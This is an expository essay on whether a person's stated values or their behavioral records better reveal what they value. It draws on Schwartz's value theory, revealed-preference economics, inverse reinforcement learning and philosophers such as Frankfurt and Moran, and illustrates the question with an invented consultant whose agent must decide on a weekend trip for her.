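# Self-presentation and behavioral traces as evidence of what a person values

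## What counts as self-presentation, a behavioral trace and a value

People leave two kinds of evidence about what matters to them. They describe themselves in memoirs, on personal websites and in statements of principle, and many of their actions leave records in calendars, bank statements and server logs. Anyone who has to decide something for another person draws on at least one kind, usually both, and the two often conflict. Psychologists, economists, doctors and judges have all worked on this problem, each with their own vocabulary. Designers of AI assistants now face it too, because an assistant that can open someone's files may find both kinds of evidence in the same folder.

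Ana, an invented example, is a consultant with two children. Last year she published an essay about going back to work after her second child, in which she wrote that family comes first. Her calendar for the same year shows 60-hour work weeks. Now a client wants her to travel for a meeting on Saturday. Ana can't be reached, and her agent (a human or AI system that makes choices on behalf of a person, called the principal) must accept or decline by this evening. The agent would decline if it went by the essay and accept if it went by the calendar.

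Researchers use the term "value-action gap" for a difference between the values a person states and those their behavior suggests. Ana appears to have one, but whether she does depends on what "value" means and what an essay and a calendar are evidence of.

### Values, preferences, habits, goals and tastes

A value is a lasting aim or standard that a person treats as important across situations and uses to guide choices. This definition is close to that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose account most survey research on values now relies on. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) draws six features of values from earlier writers. Values are beliefs bound up with feeling. They refer to desirable goals, and they hold across situations, so that honesty matters at work, in sport and among friends. People use them as standards for judging actions and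 other people. Each person ranks them by importance, and this ranking guides action, since almost anything a person does serves some values at the expense of others.

That last feature matters most for Ana. Nearly everyone cares about their family and would like to do well at something, so her agent would have learned almost nothing if she had written only that family is important to her. She wrote that "family comes first", which ranks family above the other things she values.

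A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks one option above another in a particular choice, as when Ana prefers the seven o'clock train to the nine o'clock. If she reports this in words or on a rating scale, it is a stated preference. If an observer infers it from the ticket she bought, it is a revealed preference, an idea with a long history in economics. Either way, inferring a value from a preference is risky, because different values can lead to the same preference. In Schwartz's example, a survey respondent picks free speech as the most important goal for the country. Most people who choose it presumably care about openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might also choose it out of fear of the government. Similarly, Ana might take a Saturday trip because she is ambitious, because she is worried about her job, or because she needs to pay school fees.

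Habits, goals and tastes also leave traces that an observer can mistake for evidence of values. Ana answers email at eleven at night because she has done so for years, and she would probably continue for a while even after deciding it was pointless. An everyday goal, such as making partner, ends when she achieves it or gives up. Schwartz does describe values as goals, but nobody completes a goal like honesty. A taste, like hers for window seats, is not a standard by which she judges herself or others. She thinks no less of a colleague who sits on the aisle, but she would think less of herself for missing her daughter's recital without a good reason.

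Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* also distinguishes values from traits. A person can value creativity without being creative, or conform without valuing conformity. The second possibility makes it harder to infer values from logs. A long record of Ana agreeing to what her firm asks shows that she complies, but not whether she thinks compliance is good.

### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

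Schwartz's theory holds that people everywhere recognize the same basic values but rank them differently. The original version has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He derives them from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and what groups need to survive. He arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values are compatible because one action can serve both, as a promotion serves achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence, and self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Samples from 67 countries fit this pattern. A later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and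 an Introduction* that the theory permits this because the circle is a continuum, which researchers may divide as finely as they find useful.

Benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of the people one is close to, sits opposite achievement in Schwartz's circle of values. Ana can sincerely hold both values and still have to act against one of them on Saturday. Schwartz (2022) regards such conflicts as close to universal.

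A laboratory game that Schwartz reports suggests how much the ranking matters. Ninety participants in Israel rated their values, then chose how to divide money with an unidentified member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 percent made the cooperative choice. In each of the other three subgroups, including people who rated both values high, between 35 and 43 percent did. Ninety people split four ways is a small sample, but the result suggests that knowing one of a person's values may not be enough to predict their behavior.

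The "family" in Ana's sentence is not one of Schwartz's ten values. In his older questionnaire, the item "family security" counts toward security, while being helpful, loyal and responsible toward people close by counts toward benevolence. If Ana means that her children should never have to worry about money, the 60-hour weeks may be how she puts them first, and the value-action gap shrinks or disappears. A reader can't tell from her calendar whether she means this, but might be able to from her essay.

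Researchers usually use the Portrait Values Questionnaire to find out how a person ranks these values. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much like them each person is, on six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all." They don't have to name any values, but the method assumes that they can recognize their values in somebody else even if they have never put them into words.

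GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, describes how to score the 21-item version. The researcher reverses the answers so that 6 means "very much like me," averages the two or three items for each value, and subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 items. Without the subtraction, differences between people's scores would mostly reflect how high they tend to rate everything. Suppose Ana averages 6.0 on benevolence, 5.5 on achievement and 5.0 overall. Her centered scores are +1.0 and +0.5. Her brother, who gives lower ratings in general, averages 5.0 on benevolence and 3.0 overall, so his centered score for benevolence is +2.0. His raw score is lower than hers, but he rates benevolence further above his overall average than she does.

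Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the newest version of the questionnaire in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. It has 20 single-sentence items, and the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes across Europe, adopted it for its 2025–26 round. When the researchers tried it out in interviews, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were at present, so the team added the word "now" to the instructions. Values are lasting but not necessarily permanent, so a document that was accurate when its author wrote it can go out of date.

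In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a 57-item version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliability here means that people's answers to the items for one value are consistent with one another. It is different from test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later.

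All of this is still self-report, and Schwartz raises the worry that people may claim values they don't act on. He replies that the scores are consistent with behavior, including purchases, votes and choice of medical specialty, and that in Finland and Israel the tendency to give socially approved answers was unrelated to how important people said their values were. This gives some reassurance about survey answers, but it doesn't extend to a published essay with a byline.

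### Audience, timing and cost

Self-presentation is any account a person gives of themselves knowing that others, or their later self, may read it. A behavioral trace is a record of what a person did, made as a by-product of doing it. *The Hermeneutics of Trace Data*, by Crowston, Osterlund and Jackson, follows Howison and colleagues in describing online traces more fully, as data that researchers find rather than produce, that consists of events rather than summaries, and that covers a period of time.

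The two definitions clearly separate an essay from a server log, but most sources mix self-presentation with behavioral traces. It helps to ask three questions about each source.

Evidence that a person produces for an audience may reflect impression management, which is shaping what one says or shows in order to influence how an audience sees one. Evidence produced without an audience can still be distorted by self-deceptive enhancement, a flattering self-description that the speaker believes. Accounts given in hindsight, rather than at the time, can add understanding but can also make the past seem tidier than it was. It also matters whether the evidence required a sacrifice, because someone who cares little about a cause can easily praise it but will seldom keep making sacrifices for it.

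| Source | Audience | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir | The public | Often decades later | Much labor, little per claim |
| Personal website | Anyone who looks | Current, open to revision | Low |
| Stated principles | Usually colleagues or the public | At the time, about conduct in general | Low until someone holds the person to them |
| Diary | The later self, perhaps heirs | Within hours or days | Some time |
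| Private messages | One person or a few | At the time | Usually low |
| Search queries | None intended | At the time | Almost none |
| Purchases | None to many, depending on the item | At the time | Money |
| Location records | None intended | Continuous | The hours spent there |
| Public donations | The public | At the time | Money |

Public donations are hard to classify. The donor gives up real money, which is the kind of evidence people want from behavior, but does it where others can see. Search queries have the opposite problem. Hardly anyone writes them to impress, but they take so little effort that a week of searches about Lisbon could mean a planned move, a novel or a child's homework. A diary is private, though many diarists write with a reader in mind. When Ana texts her husband that she would rather be at home, her only audience is someone she has reasons to please.

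Even a location record can capture self-presentation. Ana's phone logs that she was in the office until nine. She didn't write the log, but people sometimes stay late in order to be seen staying late. If Ana did, the log is a by-product of her self-presentation.

A source written for an audience can still be informative. In *e-Perceptions*, Vazire and Gosling had 11 observers judge the personalities of the owners of 89 personal websites, then compared those ratings with reports from the owners and people who knew them. The observers were fairly accurate, although the owners came across as somewhat more extraverted and agreeable than they were. The study measured personality, so it applies to values only by analogy.

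Ana's calendar and essay are less opposed than they first seemed. Her colleagues can see the calendar. She fills it in beforehand, so part of it is a plan, and some of the blocks are there to keep other people from scheduling meetings. Writing the essay carried some risk for her, because the partners who will vote on her promotion have read it.

### Predicting, describing and choosing

A value model is a representation of what one person values, used to predict that person's choices or to make choices for them. It might be a husband's sense of what his wife values, a paragraph in a file or a row of 19 numbers. Whether a value model is good depends on its purpose, and people tend to confuse three different purposes.

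One is predicting what the person will do. Suppose Ana has accepted eight of the last nine Saturday requests. A forecaster who knows only that will predict that she accepts the next one, and doesn't need to know whether she does so from habit or conviction. The essay becomes more useful when the choice has no precedent, such as an offer of a post abroad, because the log contains little relevant evidence.

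Describing what she cares about is different, and the eight trips are weak evidence for it because so many motives fit them. A description needs reasons, and people mostly give their reasons in words. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) treats description as separate from imitation. Its 20 participants texted with a chatbot for a month and then judged how well an AI could extract their values from the chats, answer as they would, and explain its reading of them. The AI's estimates agreed moderately with the participants' own questionnaire scores, but were too high on self-direction and too low on tradition. Thirteen of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, which is at least as much evidence of the AI's persuasiveness as of its accuracy.

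Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, also distinguish description from prediction. They take a person's centered questionnaire scores, multiply each by how relevant that value is to the question at hand (0, 0.5 or 1), and steer a language model's advice toward the two values with the highest products. If benevolence and achievement are both fully relevant to the Saturday trip, Ana's products are 1.0 and 0.5, and the advice will address both unless another value has a higher product, but it will not give her agent a yes or no. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they are not trying to predict what users choose. Ana could ignore advice that fits her profile perfectly and board the plane, and this would not count as a failure by their standard.

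The remaining job is choosing on Ana's behalf. For that, an agent needs some view of which of her motives she would want it to serve, as well as knowledge of what she tends to do and what she cares about. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of their own motives or desires. If Ana says yes to clients because she finds it hard to say no, and wishes she didn't, then accurately forecasting her behavior means predicting something she would like to stop doing. Medicine and law face a more severe form of this problem when patients can no longer speak for themselves. One standard used there is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the incapacitated person would have decided.

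So a source can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Location records are excellent for predicting where Ana will be on Saturday but nearly useless for learning why. Suppose the agent also finds a message she sent her sister last week saying, "I have to stop saying yes to Saturdays." It took her no effort to write, and she has sent much the same message every spring and gone on traveling. A forecaster should therefore mostly ignore it, but an agent about to answer the client on her behalf has much more reason to take it seriously.

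## The case for trusting behavior

Ana's agent could settle the Saturday question by ignoring her essay. Ana has accepted eight of the last nine requests, and each one took a day she could have spent with her children. The essay took perhaps a weekend. People who would go by the calendar think this difference settles the question, because what someone gives up for a thing shows how much she values it.

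### What a choice costs

Ana can say that her family, her clients and her health all come first, but she can't give all three the same Saturday. A choice made under a limit is evidence of how much of one thing a person will give up for another, and her agent needs that more than a list of things she approves of. Such choices are also hard to fake.

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford tells an old joke that takes this reasoning too far. An economist and a friend walk past a sports car dealership, and the friend says he would really like one of those cars. "No you wouldn't," says the economist, because the friend hasn't bought one. The friend obviously meant that he would like the car if he had the money. A choice shows what someone prefers only among the options they had. If Ana's firm has never offered her a 30-hour week, her 60-hour weeks don't show that she would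 refuse one. A careful defender of behavior as evidence will agree, and will want to know what other options she had.

### Samuelson's two budgets

The economist Paul Samuelson built a theory on that question. When he started out in the 1930s, economists said that people choose whatever gives them the most utility, or satisfaction, but they had no way to measure it. In *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalls that when challenged, they argued in a circle, saying that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Exaggerating "only a little," he summarizes this as "people do what they do." In 1938 he proposed to start again from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). He wanted to know what a shopper would have to do to prove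 that she was not maximizing anything.

Two purchases can be enough to show something about what a person values. Suppose Ana budgets $100 a month for outings with her children and dinners with colleagues, and the prices change between January and February.

| Month | Price of an outing | Price of a dinner | What she buys for $100 | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $20 | 2 outings, 4 dinners | $80 |
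| February | $20 | $10 | 4 outings, 2 dinners | $80 |

Each month, Ana could have bought the other month's bundle and kept $20, but she didn't. She therefore seems to prefer the January bundle in January and the February bundle in February, and no single ranking fits both choices. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which roughly requires that someone who chooses one bundle when she could have had another does not choose the other when the first is still available.

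Suppose that in February she had bought one outing and eight dinners instead. That would also have cost $100, but at January prices it would have cost $170, so she couldn't have afforded it in January. The contradiction disappears, and an observer learns that she would give up an outing for four more dinners. Samuelson suspected that a similar rule for longer chains of choices would complete the theory, but he couldn't prove it, and Hendrik Houthakker later did.

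The test assumes that Ana's tastes stayed the same. If the school holidays fell in February, her purchases make sense. Still, Samuelson gave economists a claim about choices that evidence could refute, which the circular version of utility theory had not done.

Amartya Sen, another economist, argued that a person can fail the test and still know exactly what she likes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, a dinner guest named Erna is offered a fruit basket that holds a single apple. She takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last piece. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Judged by her choices, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, although she likes apples equally in both.

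The obvious repair is to treat "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. That works only if the log records what else was in the basket. And if the observer divides options finely enough, he can make any two choices consistent, but then he is only restating what people did.

Sen's other objection is less serious here. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you act because you think something is wrong, even when doing so makes you worse off. Commitment is a problem for economists who want to infer people's welfare from their purchases. But a value model is supposed to include commitments, so finding one would be useful to Ana's agent. The agent would have trouble recognizing one, though, because her calendar doesn't record why she works on Saturdays.

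### What the chooser believed

In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs. He uses the example of Romeo, who drinks poison beside the sleeping Juliet because he thinks she is dead. Judging by his choice alone, he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman also argues that economists already take beliefs into account, whatever they say about their method. He had urged them to abandon the notion of revealed preference in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), and in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) he still calls the theory "completely untenable."

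Ana's position may be a milder version of Romeo's. Suppose she believes that the partners mark down anyone who refuses a Saturday, and in fact none of them keeps track. Her eight trips then show what she would give up to avoid a penalty she wrongly expects.

Some economists reply that economics does not deal with mental processes, and several philosophers have defended leaving the causes of choice unexamined when the purpose allows it. This seems right for forecasting. An airline that wants to know how many consultants will fly on Saturday can ignore their beliefs about the partners, provided those beliefs stay the same. An agent choosing for Ana can't ignore her beliefs, because she would presumably want it to act on the truth about the partners.

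False beliefs also affect a standard use of revealed preference, inferring how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that this method requires workers to judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. People who take dangerous jobs also have unusual preferences, and the jobs differ from safer ones in other ways that affect pay.

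The paper gives three reasons why revealed preference is "not automatically superior" to stated preference. First, people often say one thing and choose another, as when they rate relationships above income but take the better-paid job, so neither method can be presumed reliable. Second, the prices of things like health and long life rarely vary in a way that lets researchers isolate their effect. Third, people act against their own intentions. For example, someone may believe that life is priceless and still not fasten a seatbelt.

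Abdel Haq and colleagues instead asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The researchers wrote life stories of three to five paragraphs and varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death, from 60 to 90. Because each story covered a completed life, respondents didn't have to weigh small probabilities. In the main sample, 2,907 Americans made 29,748 choices. When respondents saw the same pair of stories again about four weeks later, they picked the same one 74 percent of the time, which is the rate we would expect if about 30 percent of their answers were random.

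The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices correlated with a respondent's at 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before answering, while two respondents' choices correlated at 0.22. The researchers think this suggests that the human writing used to train the model contains a lot of information about what people value. They suggest that such writing may sometimes be more informative than behavior, which temptation and inattention can affect.

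That suggestion goes beyond the experiment. No participant gave up money or years of life, so a defender of behavior can reply that the experiment compares one kind of words with another. The results also concern typical Americans, and the model did not get meaningfully better when the researchers gave it a respondent's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes. The three reasons are arguments that the study did not set out to test, but they weaken the claim that choices are informative because they require giving something up. That claim depends on what the chooser thought she was giving up, which a log seldom includes.

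### Valuing as a way of living

A philosophical version of the case doesn't rely on prices. Schwitzgebel (2012) writes in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that "to have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way." A man who values his marriage will tend to say so. He will also tend to spend time working through its tensions without resenting it, accept some damage to his career for its sake, and feel alarmed if his wife seems to be drifting away. On this account, valuing the marriage consists mostly of having these tendencies, so they are more than symptoms of the value.

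Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from another planet who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, enjoy doing it and admire others who do it well. He thinks we would naturally say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even if they turned out to be made of balsa wood. He also describes Ethan, a 19-year-old neighbor who had a new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. Schwitzgebel never asked Ethan which mattered more to him, but argues that Ethan valued the truck more than college if the rest of his life followed the same pattern.

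Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues against the view that people believe, and by extension value, what they sincerely endorse on reflection. He uses himself as an example. He sincerely says that his children's happiness is far more important than their academic success, then asks whether signs of their emotional health actually please him more than good grades do. If sincerely endorsing the claim were enough to believe it, he would have no reason to check. He prefers a definition of belief that requires people to check, because he thinks the alternative lets them keep a flattering picture of themselves. His argument is about which definition does more good, so it leaves open how reliable people's endorsements are as evidence.

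Opponents have a good example in Ben, who reads and understands that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but still drives toward it on each of the next two mornings. The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Ben knows the bridge is closed and drives there merely out of habit, because they identify belief with what guides a person's thoughtful responses. If values work the same way, Ana's calendar may largely reflect habits like Ben's.

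Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, answers that people like Ben are in between believing and not believing, so it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. He says the same of Juliet, a white professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark than when a white one does. In such cases he recommends dropping the question of whether the person has the belief and describing when they act and feel one way and when the other.

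Schwitzgebel's account supports relying on the calendar less than one might expect. Under it, Ana probably puts her family first only in some respects, and her agent can't decide from that whether to accept. The account also includes a person's feelings and what she would do in situations that haven't come up. If Ana is miserable at the airport every Saturday, her misery is part of what she values, but her calendar shows only the flight.

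Huckleberry Finn is the best-known case of someone whose conduct is better than his principles. In Mark Twain's novel, he helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this wrongs Jim's owner. When two men hunting for runaways question him, he means to give Jim up, as his stated principles require, but finds that he can't and lies to protect him. Afterwards he condemns himself as weak. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit because his time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to that fact even though he doesn't consider it in his conscious reasoning.

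Huck's case shows that principles can be a poor guide to what someone cares about, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Juliet's principles are better than her behavior, and few people would want an agent to imitate her biases when grading papers for her. Readers side with Huck's behavior and Juliet's principles largely because they already know which is morally better in each case. They also know about Huck's struggle because he describes it as the novel's narrator. A bare record of his actions would show a boy traveling with a runaway and lying to two armed men, which he might have done because he wanted company or was afraid.

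### Inferring a reward function

Computer scientists developed a similar idea. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and software searches for the behavior that earns the highest total score. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes behavior and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible. Their method looked for the function under which the observed behavior outscored the alternatives by the widest margin.

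Unlike a copy of someone's behavior, a reward function can apply to new situations, such as Ana's offer of a job abroad, and it lets a machine pursue the person's aims more skillfully than the person does.

People make mistakes, so later methods assume only that they choose better options more often. A common version makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its value. Ana has accepted eight requests and declined one, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the estimated value of accepting is ln 8, or about 2.1 units, higher than that of declining. This works if her errors are random. If she says yes because she finds it hard to say no, her errors all favor accepting, and each further yes raises the probability the software assigns to her liking work on Saturdays.

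More observation won't necessarily help, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The person's behavior is p(R), the planner applied to the reward function. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both R and p from it. But for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behavior. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behavior. It also assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

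A chess player who leaves his queen where his opponent can capture it, and loses, may want to win but play badly. We can model him with a reward of +1 for the move that saves the queen and −1 for the move that loses it, and a planner that picks the move with the lowest reward. But he may instead want to lose and play well. In that case the rewards are reversed and the planner picks the move with the highest reward, so he still loses the queen. The same reversal works for every position, so a player who wants to win and plays this badly would make the same moves in every game as one who wants to lose and plays well. In symbols, if R is the reward, p is the planner, and −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R).

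The theory that the player wants to lose and plays well toward that goal is about as simple as the theory that he wants to win and plays badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Turning one theory into the other only requires reversing two signs, which takes very little code. Some explanations that give the player no goal at all are simpler than either, because a realistic account has to describe his human weaknesses. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew the true explanation.

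*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers, compares this with a pair of physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory. Similarly, a gambler betting on the player's next game doesn't care whether the player wants to win, but a coach does, because helping him win and helping him lose require opposite advice. Ana's agent, like the coach, has to know what she wants in order to help her.

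To get any further, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's aims or mistakes that observation alone can't supply. Spectators make them without noticing. They agree that the player blundered because they assume that people who enter chess tournaments want to win. They are almost certainly right, but they didn't learn it from his moves. Groaning when he loses his queen and saying "I wanted to win that one" are also behavior, so interpreting them takes an assumption too. Either is good evidence once the spectators assume that people usually mean such things.

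## The case for trusting what people say they value

When a chess player makes a move that loses his queen and later says "I wanted to win that one," he gives evidence about his aim and disowns the move. People who trust what a person says she values over the record of what she does think that disowning an action is more than another piece of evidence about it. On their view, a person helps determine which of her actions express her values, and an observer who only counts the actions leaves that out.

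### Desires a person disowns

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which points out that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

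Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also feel torn between taking the drug and refraining, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore his craving if it faded. Logs of their doses could be identical. Yet only the unwilling addict has taken sides against his craving, which Frankfurt thinks makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own."

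The unwilling addict's struggle often leaves behavioral traces too, such as appointments at a clinic. But an observer who sees a man throw his drugs away on Monday and buy more on Tuesday still has to decide which of these was the lapse. Reversing the signs fits his behavior equally well, as it did for the chess player, but the man can tell us which act was the lapse.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, denies that wanting to do something always gives a person some reason to do it. The person has to decide whether to accept the desire as his own. If he does, it gets a place among his priorities, perhaps a low one, but if he disowns it, it gets none. Frankfurt's example is a father who feels a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. It would be absurd to say that the father has a weak reason to kill his son, which his other reasons outweigh.

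This directly challenges methods that infer what people want from how often they choose it, because those methods count all eight of Ana's Saturday trips whatever she thinks of her motive.

Still, Frankfurt gives behavior more weight than his examples suggest, because he regards accepting one's own motives as the default. People mostly do it without noticing, and sometimes in "weary resignation." So Ana's agent may presume that she accepts the motives she acts on until something indicates otherwise. Her message to her sister, "I have to stop saying yes to Saturdays," is a clear sign that she doesn't accept one of them. The line in her essay is a weaker sign, because she can rank her family first without disowning any particular motive.

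### What moves a person and what she judges worthwhile

The philosopher Gary Watson accepted the contrast but thought Frankfurt had explained it badly. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why it should have special authority. Frankfurt had expected this objection and answered that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary. He thought people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that any wish about their own desires follows from the answer.

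Watson separates what moves a person from what she judges to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to inflict it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment," as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

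That definition ties values closely to speech, but it also rules out much of what people say. A strong desire can color someone's judgment while it lasts, so Ana might sincerely call the trip worthwhile only while the client is on the phone. Watson also describes a person whose upbringing taught him to think of divorce as always wrong. He remains averse to it even though he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage, and Watson denies that he values what the aversion protects. People can also repeat "family comes first" because of their upbringing.

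Behavior can also rule out a claimed value. If someone never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would conclude that she didn't hold it. Ana passes this test easily, since she has turned down one Saturday and tells her husband that she would rather be at home. But passing doesn't show how highly she ranks the value, because on Watson's account a motive's strength is distinct from its place in her ranking.

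### Saying as deciding

Frankfurt and Watson explain how behavior can misrepresent a person's values, but not why her own statements should do better, since she might be wrong about what she judges or endorses. Richard Moran answers in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people often make up their minds in saying what they think or want. If someone asks Ana whether her children matter more than her promotion, she will normally think about her children and the promotion rather than look for clues about herself. Her answer may settle a question that was open until she considered it.

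McGeer explains in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007) that Moran is claiming that what a person thinks is up to her, not that she always knows best what she thinks. Moran asks us to imagine someone who can perceive every state of her own mind without error but can't influence any of them. Something would be badly wrong with this person despite her accuracy.

Moran also discusses a gambler from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* who has resolved to quit. When he is near the tables again, he examines his resolution as though it were a fact about somebody else and finds nothing in it that will stop him, because it could only stop him if he kept standing by it. Moran thinks that falling back on one's track record at such moments can be a way of avoiding responsibility. If Ana's daughter asks whether she will come to the recital and Ana replies, "I've missed four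 of the last five," her forecast may be excellent, but she hasn't told her daughter whether she intends to come.

Other philosophers reject this account of self-knowledge. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler defends the view that people know their own attitudes through evidence, against the charge that this makes them mere spectators of their minds. Some of the disagreement goes away if we separate deciding from following through. Ana may decide, by thinking it over, that family comes first, but she needs evidence to learn whether the decision has had any effect on her.

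Like Schwitzgebel, McGeer thinks that an attitude involves many dispositions, and that a single judgment doesn't guarantee them all. She therefore treats statements about oneself as commitments. Other people rely on these commitments and hold the speaker to them, and the speaker learns to hold herself to them. When the speaker's actions don't match her words, she can apologize, explain, take back what she said or change what she does.

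Keeping such a commitment sometimes takes outside help. A novice pilot may know that her sense of balance misleads her in certain conditions and still find it hard to trust her instruments instead, so she arranges for a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot. Moran regards relying on such aids as a sign that a person is alienated from her own attitudes. McGeer disagrees, and defends them with the case of Mr. Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth but has promised to support young Fred Vincy's courtship of her. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let Fred ruin his chances with Mary. He tells Fred about the temptation, partly to make it harder to give in to. McGeer finds this admirable, and it is hard to disagree.

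If Ana has really committed to staying home on Saturdays, her agent is helping her do what she has decided to do when it declines the client.

On this account, a stated principle can be an instruction as well as a report. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter," the detective should correct his notes. But if the list says "butter" and the man comes home with margarine, he doesn't fix the mistake by changing the list. A value model built only from Ana's calendar is like the detective's notes. If "family comes first" works like the shopping list, her Saturdays away are failures to live up to it.

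### The argument from autonomy

Putting these ideas together gives an argument that statements should have priority:

1. A competent adult is entitled to decide what to live by in her own affairs.
2. When she says on reflection what she values, she makes or reaffirms such a decision.
3. An agent who sets her statement aside because her past lapses predict something else replaces her decision with a forecast.
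4. Someone who acts on her behalf should not replace her decisions.
5. So when her statements and her record conflict, the agent should follow her statements.

The third and fourth premises draw on a common worry about being managed. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson describes an "objective" attitude, in which we see a person as a problem to be managed, treated and controlled. People tend to adopt it when someone is deluded or when her behavior makes no sense to them. An agent who tells Ana "you always give in, so I accepted for you" adopts it toward her even though she is of sound mind. Substituted judgment also rests on respect for a person's own decisions.

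It is less clear that the record consists of lapses. Ana made a decision each time she accepted a Saturday, and she may have thought hard about some of them. If her decisions deserve respect, those eight do too. Anyone who gives the essay priority has to show that the trips went against her considered judgment. The essay alone can't show that, though the message to her sister comes closer.

The second premise fails for many statements. People sometimes write what sounds good, or flatter themselves without realizing it. Even a sincere principle may be too vague to follow. A shopper can follow a list because they know what counts as butter, but "family comes first" doesn't settle whether one important client meeting is an exception.

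McGeer finds a frightening version of this problem in another character from *Middlemarch*, the banker Nicholas Bulstrode. He sincerely believes that he lives to serve God, but he does not see his own immense need to feel important, and he interprets whatever satisfies it as service to God. He becomes a fence for stolen goods this way, and eventually something close to a murderer. As far as he can tell, his words and deeds agree perfectly. An agent who followed his stated principle would need him to say what it required, and his self-deception would distort his answer.

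### What people know about their own choices

Psychologists have given a more general reason to doubt what people say they value. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. People sometimes didn't notice what had influenced them, or noticed it but didn't realize it had affected their response. In the article's most famous study, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the far-right pair about four times as often as the far-left pair, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice.

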